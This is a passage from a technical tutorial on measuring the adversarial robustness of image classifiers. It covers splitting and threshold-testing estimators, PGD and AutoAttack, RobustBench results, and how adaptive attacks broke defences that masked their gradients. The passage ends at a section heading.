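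If the model never fails in the ball, the level never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore set a threshold $P_{\min}$, stop when the running product falls below it, and report zero. The product can only shrink, so a longer run would also have given an estimate below the threshold. However, the true failure probability could still be above $P_{\min}$ if the sampled points missed the failing region.

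### Tests of splitting

Webb and colleagues first used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network comes with 500 properties, each a requirement on the output over a given set of inputs. Verifiers had already shown that 172 of them can be violated and 328 cannot. Splitting found violations of all 172, whereas plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed the 8 rarest. Both methods estimated a violation probability of zero for the other 328. A plain sampling run took about 3 minutes, and a typical splitting run took about 3 seconds.

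The eight misses are good evidence for splitting because the right answers were known. The times are less informative because the plain runs used 10 billion draws even on properties where failures were common enough for a few thousand to suffice. A random walk can also easily explore a space with only six inputs.

Further tests used larger inputs and networks, with uniform noise in an L-infinity ball.

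| Test | Inputs | Plain draws | Time, plain | Time, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision detection | 6 | 10 billion | about 3 minutes | about 3 seconds |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 784 and 3,072 | 5 billion | about 20 minutes | a few minutes |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), DenseNet | 3,072 | 5 million | about an hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

The two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. On MNIST, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy, but CIFAR-10 needed more. The DenseNet, with about 2 million parameters, used so much memory that Webb and colleagues processed only 300 points at a time and set $N$ to 300.

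With 5 million plain draws, the DenseNet comparison can't precisely check probabilities much below one in 100,000. For rarer failures, the evidence is that 30 repeated runs gave similar estimates and that the estimates stabilized as the number of moves increased. Both are good signs, but the runs will still agree if they all miss the same failing region.

The quantile, which sets the share of points kept at each level, also affected the results. On the collision network, Webb and colleagues found that keeping 25% or 50% of the points biased the estimates unless they also used many moves, although in theory keeping more than 10% reduces the variance. At 10%, using from 100 to 1,000 moves gave similar results there. An evaluator with a new model should therefore increase the number of moves until the estimate stops changing, and check it against plain sampling at a radius where failures are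 common.

Webb and colleagues' last experiment compared splitting with a verifier that Wong and Kolter published in 2018. The verifier encloses the network's outputs in a simpler set, which can also guide training to make the network easier to certify. Webb and colleagues trained an MNIST network normally for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then for another 100 with this method, gradually increasing the radius to 0.1. They ran splitting on 50 test images at radii 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with $P_{\min} = e^{-250}$, about 3 in $10^{109}$. At radius 0.1, most images already had a negligible failure probability before the extra training. At 0.2, the extra training reduced failures. At 0.3, the network improved at first but got worse after about 20 epochs.

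The share of images on which splitting reached $P_{\min}$ is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the share that the verifier certified is a lower bound. The verifier ran out of memory at radii 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.1 until epoch 32, while splitting produced a figure in every case. Webb and colleagues argue that the splitting figure is also easier to interpret, since it gives the share of images whose failures are rarer than a stated tolerance, while the verifier's figure depends on how loosely it encloses the outputs. They add that lowering $P_{\min}$ tightens the upper bound as far as one likes, but this is true only if the moving points reach the failures.

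### Testing against a threshold

An evaluator often needs to know only whether the failure probability is below a tolerance. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool for checking this. The user sets a threshold $\theta$, a precision $\eta$ and an error rate $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, PROVERO returns "yes" if the failure probability is at most $\theta$, and "no" if it is above $\theta + \eta$. In between, it may return either. A "yes" with $\theta = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.001$ therefore rules out only failure probabilities above 0.0011, which is eleven times the threshold.

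The obvious approach is to estimate the probability to within $\eta/2$ and compare it with the threshold. This needs 55 million draws for $\eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$ with the general-purpose inequality that Baluta and colleagues use as their baseline. PROVERO starts with coarser comparisons that need few draws. If the true probability is far from the threshold, one of these comparisons is enough to decide which side it is on. Otherwise PROVERO halves the interval and compares again, dividing $\delta$ among the comparisons so that the total chance of a wrong answer stays within $\delta$. It needs 4,246 draws when the threshold is 0.1 and the true probability is 0.3.

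On 33 MNIST networks, with $\theta = 0.0001$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, PROVERO used an average of 80,424 draws per image, 687 times fewer than the baseline. But the baseline uses far more draws than necessary when probabilities are small. According to the exact binomial distribution, a fixed sample of about 10,600 draws satisfies both guarantees if the answer is "yes" when no more than four fail. An evaluator may therefore do better with an ordinary binomial test when the threshold is small.

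Baluta and colleagues also tested PROVERO on five large ImageNet networks, and it gave an answer for at least 98% of cases within 2,000 seconds each. ERAN, a verifier that tries to prove there are no failures, timed out on all five. On the MNIST networks, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half the images at radii above 0.05. PROVERO does better here because it solves an easier problem, in which a "yes" allows some failures.

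They also measured the largest radius at which PROVERO certified a failure probability below about 0.1%. Within a given network, this radius correlated strongly across images with the size of the smallest perturbation that PGD found, with an average coefficient of 0.86. They suggest using the radius to compare the robustness of different networks. However, they computed each coefficient across images tested on a single network, usually 25 of them, so the results show which images are easier to attack, not which networks are.

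PRoA, the tool for rotations, blurs and colour shifts, handles the early-stopping problem with an inequality that remains valid whenever the evaluator stops, so it can keep drawing until the result is clear. However, it needs many draws. With a tolerance of 5% and an error rate of 0.0001, its formula requires about 3,800 draws without a failure before it certifies an image, while the exact binomial bound requires 180 if the number is fixed in advance. PRoA also counts a draw as a success only if every class probability changes by less than half the gap between the top two. If a model gives two classes 60% and 40%, and a rotation changes this to 80% and 20%, PRoA counts a failure even though the model predicts the same class with more confidence.

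PRoA certified 32.0% of images at that error rate on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with rotations of up to 35 degrees. Under a grid search over the angles, which approximates the worst case, the network still classified 26.9% correctly. Across the seven kinds of change tested on this network, the certified share was 2 to 22 percentage points higher than the grid result. These gaps are small compared with those for pixel noise, because a rotation has only one parameter and random draws can cover its range.

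By Zhang and colleagues' definition, one ImageNet network was certified to fail less than 5% of the time under rotation on 57.8% of images. Their description of the result contradicts this definition, because it calls 57.8% the share of images on which the network fails more than 5% of the time.

### Importance sampling and newer estimators

Importance sampling draws from a distribution $q$ that favours failures and corrects for the bias by weighting each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the original density. In the two-input network with $c = 1.9$, the evaluator could sample only the strip from $x_1 = 0.9$ to $x_1 = 1$. The strip covers 5% of the square, so each failure gets a weight of 0.05. About 51.25% of draws fail, which gives the correct answer of 2.56%. If the strip started at $x_1 = 0.95$ instead, every draw would fail and every run would return exactly 2.5%, so the evaluator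 could not tell from the results that the two corner triangles were missing.

Mangal and colleagues use a verification technique to enclose all the inputs that might violate their requirement, then sample inside the enclosure. This guards against missing a failure region, but they report no experiments. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, use an exact optimiser to find the most likely failure point in each part of the failing set, and centre Gaussian draws on all of these points. They explain that if one point is left out, most runs miss its region, but an occasional draw lands there and gets such a large weight that the estimate jumps. Arief, Cen and colleagues similarly warn that in tests of autonomous vehicles, rare failures can lead to serious underestimates of risk that are hard to detect.

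One safeguard is to mix some draws from the original distribution into $q$, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does for control systems. If a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10. The sample can still miss failures that the original distribution almost never produces. Because importance sampling scales poorly with the number of inputs, Webb and colleagues chose splitting instead.

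Several later methods use information about the network that Webb and colleagues left out. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a test of whether the failure probability is below a critical level, with guarantees that hold for finite samples. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), by the same researchers, uses the network's gradients to speed up the estimate. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks to decide where to sample. Tit and Furon acknowledge that this method relies on the attack working and can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

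Other recent work combines sampling with the bounds that verifiers compute. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits the problem into cases according to the inputs of the hidden units and checks whether the model keeps its margin under Gaussian noise with a required probability. It estimates some of the probabilities by sampling, and its confidence in the answer exceeded 99.99% on nearly all its test problems. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses samples to estimate the range of each hidden unit, which gives tighter bounds than a guaranteed range would. These bounds hold, with a stated confidence, on at least a chosen fraction of the ball, so an attacker could still find a failure in the rest.

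Splitting needs a score, such as the margin, that shows which points are closer to failure. For systems without such a score, including language models, *SCARCE* (2026) learns its levels from data.

### How an estimate can miss failures

The moves in splitting can fail to reach a region that contains failures. Suppose 1% of the ball has margins between 0.1 and 0.2, and a separate pocket with a probability of 1 in 100 million contains the only failures. Once the level drops to 0.2, nearly all the surviving points are in the larger region. With 10,000 points, the chance that even one is in the pocket is about 1%. Small moves can't cross the higher margins between the two regions, so the points gather near a margin of 0.1 and the running product shrinks until it falls below $P_{\min}$. About 99 runs in 100 return zero, although the true probability may be far above $P_{\min}$. More starting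 points would help, as would points from an attack that had found the pocket, but more moves of the same size would not.

Even with perfect moves, the method misses failures rarer than $P_{\min}$ and failures that have no volume, like the failing edge of the two-input network at $c = 2$. Webb and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They say their method may not be appropriate against an "explicit and effective adversary", because the distance to the nearest failure may then matter more than how common failures are.

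If the linear model with 3,072 inputs has a margin of $768e$ at the clean image, an attacker needs only a quarter of the permitted change to cause an error. But the failure probability under uniform noise is below $e^{-288}$, so splitting would give an estimate of zero even with the threshold of $e^{-250}$.

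## Running a gradient attack and reading its result

In the linear model with 3,072 inputs, where splitting returns zero, a gradient attack finds a failure in one step. The gradient of the margin is the list of weights, and the sign of each weight determines which way to move that input. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so an attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it both to train networks and to test them.

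### The PGD algorithm

PGD needs a loss, a number that rises as the model gets closer to an error. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class.

1. Start at the clean input $x_0$ or at a random point in the perturbation ball.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the input. The model's parameters stay fixed.
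3. Take a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If the new point is outside the ball, project it back to the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of steps, and stop early if the model makes an error.

The best direction depends on the norm. For an L-infinity ball, every input moves by the full $\alpha$ and only the sign of its gradient matters:

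$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^t)\right).$$

For an L2 ball, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\frac{g^t}{\|g^t\|_2}\right).$$

The projection $\Pi$ takes little compute for either norm. With L-infinity, it clips each input value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. With L2, it shrinks any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$ to length $\varepsilon$. For images, the attack must also keep every pixel within its valid range.

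If PGD returns a misclassified point, anyone with the model can check the result by measuring its distance from the clean input and running the model on it once, regardless of how the attack found the point. For images, the check should use pixel values rounded to the levels that an image file can store, since rounding occasionally makes the model classify the image correctly.

If PGD doesn't find an adversarial example, the evaluator knows only that this run failed to find one with these settings. The run doesn't provide a lower bound on the margin or a probability that the model is robust.

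### Choosing the settings

More steps and more starting points make PGD stronger. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained MNIST network at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, with steps of 0.01.

| Steps | Random starts | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

They attacked their CIFAR-10 network within a radius of 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that takes a single step, left 56.1% accuracy. Seven steps of size 2 left 50.0%, and 20 steps left 45.8%. Seven steps can move a pixel by at most 14, but the ball is 16 wide, so a run that starts near one side can't reach the other. This may explain part of the drop between 7 and 20 steps. It is sensible to make the number of steps times the step size larger than $2\varepsilon$, the width of the ball, and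 preferably several times larger.

Carlini and colleagues say that attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at radius 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1/255, though they cite one case that needed a million steps. They see little point in limiting the number of steps to save computation, since hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

An attack with large steps crosses the ball quickly but can jump back and forth over a narrow peak in the loss, while one with small steps may run out of steps before it reaches a peak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few steps. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

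Random starts help because different starts can lead to different peaks. Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten has worked well. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the runs ended at many widely separated peaks with similar losses and no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD.

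The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks. Croce and Hein later ran a much more varied set of attacks on the released versions and reduced accuracy to 88.50% on MNIST and 44.04% on CIFAR-10, within two points of the original figures. The conjecture holds up much less well for networks that other groups trained by other methods.

An evaluator also has to choose between untargeted attacks, which accept any error, and targeted attacks, which aim at one wrong class at a time. Carlini and colleagues point out that untargeted attacks often lower the confidence in the correct class, while targeted ones raise the confidence in another, and the two can end at different inputs. Croce and Hein compared the two versions of one of their attacks on 36 settings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks. The targeted version left a lower accuracy on 35 of them, once by more than 12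 points, even though an untargeted attack should be easier because it has more ways to succeed. Part of this advantage may be due to extra computation, because the targeted version had nine runs per image, one for each of the nine most likely wrong classes, while the untargeted version had five. On MNIST the untargeted version was usually slightly better.

### PGD on the two-input network

The two-input network with $c = 1.9$ has a failing strip along the right-hand edge of the square. At the clean input $(0,0)$, both hidden units receive exactly zero. ReLU has no derivative at zero, and most software sets the derivative there to zero. The gradient is then zero too, so PGD never moves, however many steps it takes. It returns a margin of 1.9, and the evaluator records the input as robust. If the derivative were set to one, PGD would move straight to the right and reach the failing strip.

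A random start avoids this problem in three-quarters of the square. Take the start $(-0.2, 0.6)$ and a step size of 0.25. Only the first unit is active, so both inputs increase:

| Step | Point | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.20, 0.60) | 1.50 |
| 1 | (0.05, 0.85) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (0.30, 1.00) | 0.60 |
| 3 | (0.55, 1.00) | 0.35 |
| 4 | (0.80, 1.00) | 0.10 |
| 5 | (1.00, 1.00) | −0.10 |

In the remaining quarter, where $x_1 \le -|x_2|$, both units are off. The gradient is zero in this triangle, so any run that starts there never moves. A single random start therefore fails 25% of the time. Ten independent starts all fail with probability $0.25^{10}$, about one in a million.

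PGD does worse on the L2 disc of radius 1 with the same network. When a run starts in the upper quarter of the disc, where $x_2 > |x_1|$, only the first unit is active. Each step adds the same amount to both inputs, and each projection multiplies both by the same factor, so $x_2$ never drops below $x_1$. The run ends near $(0.71, 0.71)$ with a margin of 0.49, although the loss would rise again just past the diagonal. Runs that start in the lower quarter get stuck in the same way, and the left-hand quarter has no gradient, so only runs that start in the right-hand quarter succeed.

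| Chance of finding no failure | Square | Disc |
|---|---|---|
| PGD from (0,0) | 100% | 100% |
| PGD, one random start | 25% | 75% |
| PGD, ten random starts | 0.0001% | 5.6% |
| 100 uniform random draws | 7.5% | 51% |

Random sampling beats PGD from the clean input on both shapes, and on the square it also beats PGD from one random start. PGD with ten random starts and ten steps from each beats 100 random draws on both shapes. It needs about 100 gradient computations, each of which takes a few times as much compute as running the model once. Random draws can cover the ball reasonably well when there are only two inputs, but usually not when there are thousands. PGD can stall in the same ways as it does on this network at any size.

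### Attacks that repair PGD's weaknesses

Cross-entropy can also stall an attack. Its gradient is a sum of terms weighted by how far the model's probabilities are from complete certainty. If the correct class's score leads by 110, the other classes have probabilities of around $10^{-48}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, even if a small change to the input could cause an error. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 can produce this effect without changing any classification.

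Croce and Hein ran PGD with cross-entropy on a CIFAR-10 network from a 2019 defence called *Controlling Neural Level Sets*. The attack was ineffective because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made the same attack work much better.

The Carlini–Wagner loss avoids probabilities altogether. In its simplest form it is the best wrong score minus the correct score,

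$$\mathrm{CW}(x) = \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x) - f_y(x),$$

which is the margin with its sign reversed. It is positive exactly when the model errs, and its gradient doesn't fade as the model becomes more confident. Its size still depends on the scale of the scores, so Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. "Logits" is another name for a network's scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant then has no effect on the loss. DLR needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on the two-input network.

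Auto-PGD, also from Croce and Hein, replaces the fixed step size with an automatic schedule. The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$, large enough to cross the whole ball, and can be halved at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the step size wasn't halved at that checkpoint. After each halving, it returns to the best point so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one as momentum.

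Momentum can get PGD past the diagonal in the L2 disc. From the start $(0, 0.5)$, ordinary PGD gets stuck near $(0.71, 0.71)$. Auto-PGD, which uses momentum, overshoots the diagonal on its third step. There the second unit switches on and the gradient turns to the right, and Auto-PGD finds a failure on its fifth step. In the left-hand quarter, Auto-PGD has no gradient to build momentum from, so it stalls as PGD does.

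On 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, the best general-purpose version of ordinary PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the Carlini–Wagner loss. Auto-PGD left 54.00% and 49.46%. Changing the loss lowered accuracy about five times as much as changing the step schedule. DLR was close to Carlini–Wagner on average but failed less severely. On individual networks, Carlini–Wagner left up to 21 points more accuracy than DLR and never more than 5 points less.

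FAB, an earlier attack by Croce and Hein, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed radius. At each step, FAB treats the decision boundary as flat and moves towards it. It uses the gradients of the class scores, so it can work on models where the cross-entropy gradient has vanished. The attack counts as a success if the perturbation it finds is within the fixed radius.

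Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes to the input and keeps each one that moves the model's scores closer to an error. Because each new change builds on those already kept, the attack is far more effective than independent random draws. It can also cross regions where the gradient is useless.

Another approach uses the fact that the hidden units of a ReLU network divide the input space into regions where the scores are linear functions of the input. Within each region, convex optimisation can find the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, solve this problem in up to 500 regions per image, sampling new regions close to the best point so far. Their method treats a unit at exactly zero as active. On the two-input network, that places the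 clean input in the region where the margin is $1.9 - 2x_1$, and solving the problem there gives $(0.95, 0)$, the nearest failing point. On larger networks, they found that PGD and the original Carlini–Wagner attack sometimes greatly overestimated L2 robustness, especially for networks trained to resist L-infinity changes. A large network has too many regions to search them all, so a failed search doesn't prove that the network is robust.

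### Combining attacks image by image

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that evaluators don't have to tune them:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, for one run of 100 steps;
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes;
- FAB, also targeted, for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes;
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries to the model.

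Nine targets cover every wrong class in CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they leave 990 wrong classes that no targeted run aims at.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks. The table shows the accuracy of five of them under each attack. The last three use defences that other groups published in 2019 and 2020. The k-Winners-Take-All network keeps only the largest activations in each layer.

| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
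|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Jacobian regularization, CIFAR-10 | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

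An evaluator who ran only Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would have rated the level-set network by far the most robust of the four CIFAR-10 networks. An evaluator who ran only FAB would have rated the k-Winners network the most robust, because FAB found no errors on it. Targeted DLR was the most dependable single attack. Across all the deterministic networks, it never fell more than 12 points behind the best attack, while cross-entropy fell up to 89 points behind, Square up to 70 and FAB up to 59.

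The last column counts an image as correct only if the model withstands all four attacks on it. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-example reporting. Let $s_a(x)$ be 1 if the model is still right on image $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ images,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \min_a s_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_x s_a(x).$$

The left side uses the most damaging attack for each image, and the right side uses the single attack that did best overall. If one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 70, each leaves 60% accuracy, but together they leave 30%. The lower figure is the right one because a single counterexample shows that an image isn't robust. Both sides are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the left one is tighter. An extra attack can only lower it, so adding a weak one uses computing time but doesn't make the estimate worse, provided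 that the evaluator checks every success.

Carlini and colleagues note that the best single attack often comes close to the combined figure. In the table, the difference is about half a point or less on four of the five networks. On the k-Winners network it is almost two points, so about one image in 50 survived Square Attack but was broken by at least one other attack. Per-example reporting also prevents unhelpful comparisons in which one model does better against one attack and a second model does better against another.

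An evaluator can get the same figure with less work by running each attack only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. In an example in the documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page, the model classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly before any attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy made it misclassify 19 of those, and Auto-PGD with DLR made it misclassify one of the remaining 27. That left 26 correct, an accuracy of 52%. A basic PGD attack on the same 50 images had left accuracy at 58%.

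For 48 of the 49 networks, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. For the other, it gave an accuracy 0.03 points higher. The accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 networks, and by more than 30 for 8 of those. Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, which may explain small differences but not differences of more than 10 points.

Models that make random choices when they classify need a different procedure, because a perturbation may succeed on one run and fail on the next. For these models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD. They left out FAB because it returns points so close to the decision boundary that a slight change in the model can make it classify them correctly.

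### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the leaderboard accepts only models that have generally non-zero gradients, make no random choices when they classify, and don't run an optimisation loop for each input. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

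On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the best RobustBench entry in April 2026 had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack. It is a very large network whose training included 300 million synthetic images. The network from Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% accuracy under attack, and an ordinarily trained network has 0%. On CIFAR-100, the best entry had 75.22% accuracy on clean images and 42.67% under AutoAttack, which a newer attack called MALT lowered to 42.66%.

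The highest AutoAttack score on the CIFAR-10 list is actually 75.28%. It belongs to MeanSparse, a method that adds an extra operation to a network that has already been trained, in this case the 73.71% network. An attack that replaced the operation with a smoother one when computing gradients lowered the score to 73.10%, so MeanSparse ranks second. The same thing happened with two other networks:

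| Base network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rank 1 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, rank 4 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, rank 1 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three apparent gains turned into small losses. The k-Winners network dropped further, from 18.50% to 7.40%, under Square Attack with 30 restarts and Auto-PGD with one.

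One of the lowest-ranked CIFAR-10 entries, a five-layer network trained to be easy to verify, has the most certain score. Its accuracy is only 44.73% on clean images and falls to 32.64% under AutoAttack. A verifier proved that its robust accuracy is at least 32.24%, so the true value is known to within 0.4 points. No such proof is listed for the top entry, so its score of 73.71% is only an upper bound.

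## Checking whether the attack was strong enough

AutoAttack reduced a k-Winners network's accuracy to 18.50%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack written for that defence, which reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a network for which the defence's original paper had claimed 50.0%. AutoAttack's figure was therefore a very loose upper bound on robust accuracy. No test can rule out such a loose bound for a new model, but attacks tend to fail in a few known ways, most of which leave signs that a tester can look for.

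### How a model can defeat an attack and stay vulnerable

Gradient masking can be accidental or deliberate. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose construction always causes it, and found that their gradients were shattered, random, or either vanishing or exploding.

A shattered gradient is one that doesn't exist or points the wrong way. Suppose a defence rounds both inputs of the two-input network with $c = 1.9$ to the nearest 0.1. Failures become slightly more common, rising from 2.56% to 2.75% of uniform draws. But rounding is flat between its jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it starts. PGD from one random start now misses the failures 97% of the time, up from 25% without rounding.

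Athalye and colleagues' remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model, rounding included, to get the scores, and replaces the rounding with a smooth function only when computing the gradient. The simplest such function returns its input unchanged. With this replacement, PGD from $(-0.2, 0.6)$ finds a failure in five steps, as it did before the rounding was added.

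Random gradients come from models that make random choices when they classify, such as adding noise to the image. Each gradient then reflects one draw of the noise. If the true gradient for a pixel is 1 and the noise in it has a standard deviation of 10, a single gradient has the right sign only 54% of the time. The attacker can average several gradients at each step:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[L_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L_{r_i}(x),$$

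where $L_r$ is the loss when the model draws the random values $r$. Averaging 100 gradients raises the share of correct signs to 84%, and averaging 400 raises it to 98%. This technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Vanishing and exploding gradients are typical of defences that clean up the input in a loop. Over 100 passes, a gradient that shrinks by a tenth each time falls to less than 1/37,000 of its original size, and one that grows by a tenth each time increases nearly 14,000-fold. An attacker can use BPDA to skip the loop when computing the gradient, or search only among inputs that the loop leaves unchanged.

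The k-Winners defence masks gradients on purpose. A tiny change to the input alters which activations each layer keeps, so the loss jumps from one plateau to another. Tramèr and colleagues saw several such jumps while changing an input by no more than 0.1%. To attack the defence despite these jumps, they estimated the average slope of the loss from 20,000 random perturbations at each step. Their text describes taking differences in the loss, but the printed formula averages gradients. Differences are the right choice for reproducing the method, because gradients taken on the plateaus contain no information about the jumps.

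An attack can also fail on a model with good gradients if the attack uses the wrong loss. Cross-entropy loss, for example, can saturate. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues tested gave the top class a score near 0 and the others scores near −200. Dividing the scores by a constant had made PGD effective on the level-set network, but here it lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The defence classifies an image by finding which of several fixed target points, one per class, is nearest to the image's internal features. An attack that moved those features directly towards each wrong target lowered accuracy to under 0.5%.

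An attack can increase some losses without bringing the classifier closer to an error. In a defence called asymmetrical adversarial training, each class has its own detector, and one version of the classifier picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. Raising both by 4 increases this loss from 3 to 7, but the classifier still picks the correct class. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximised the wrong class's score minus the correct class's, for one wrong class at a time, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

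Finally, an attack may leave out part of the defence. The detector in *The Odds are Odd* flags an image as adversarial if adding noise changes its scores in an unusual way. It catches images made by PGD, which have abnormally high confidence, and images made by attacks that look for the smallest change, which are abnormally close to the decision boundary. The paper claimed a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues instead steered each image towards the scores of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the adversarial images, and none once they also averaged over the noise (EOT). The original evaluation had used EOT too, but with an objective that still pushed confidence too high.

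### What the re-evaluations found

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. The remaining two defences used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

Tramèr and colleagues note that almost no defence papers tested adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and reported results for every one they selected. They broke all thirteen, at least in part. The researchers behind twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those behind the other didn't reply.

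The table lists some results from both studies. All are for L-infinity attacks at a radius of about 8/255, except for the ensemble, where the radius was 0.01.

| Defence | Re-tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, cleans the image with a generative model | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
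| k-Winners, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |

A defence can fail without its accuracy falling to zero. Mixup inference blends each image with others before classifying it. It had 43.9% accuracy under the new attack, but the adversarially trained network it was applied to scored 42.5% on its own, so nearly all of the robustness came from that network.

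Several defences made adversarial training worse. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it scored 30%, while adversarial training alone scored close to 50%. ME-Net, which drops random pixels and reconstructs the image, scored 32%, against more than 40% for adversarial training alone. In each case the defence had probably weakened the attack that generated the training images, so the model never learned to resist stronger attacks.

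These studies are good evidence that authors overestimate their own defences, but they don't give a failure rate for defences in general. Only the 2018 study covered every eligible paper at a conference, and there were nine such papers. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that there was one re-evaluation for every ten defence papers. Croce and Hein's 49 networks are a broader sample, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to more than 10 percentage points below the reported figure on 13 of them.

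### Ensemble Everything Everywhere, from claim to break

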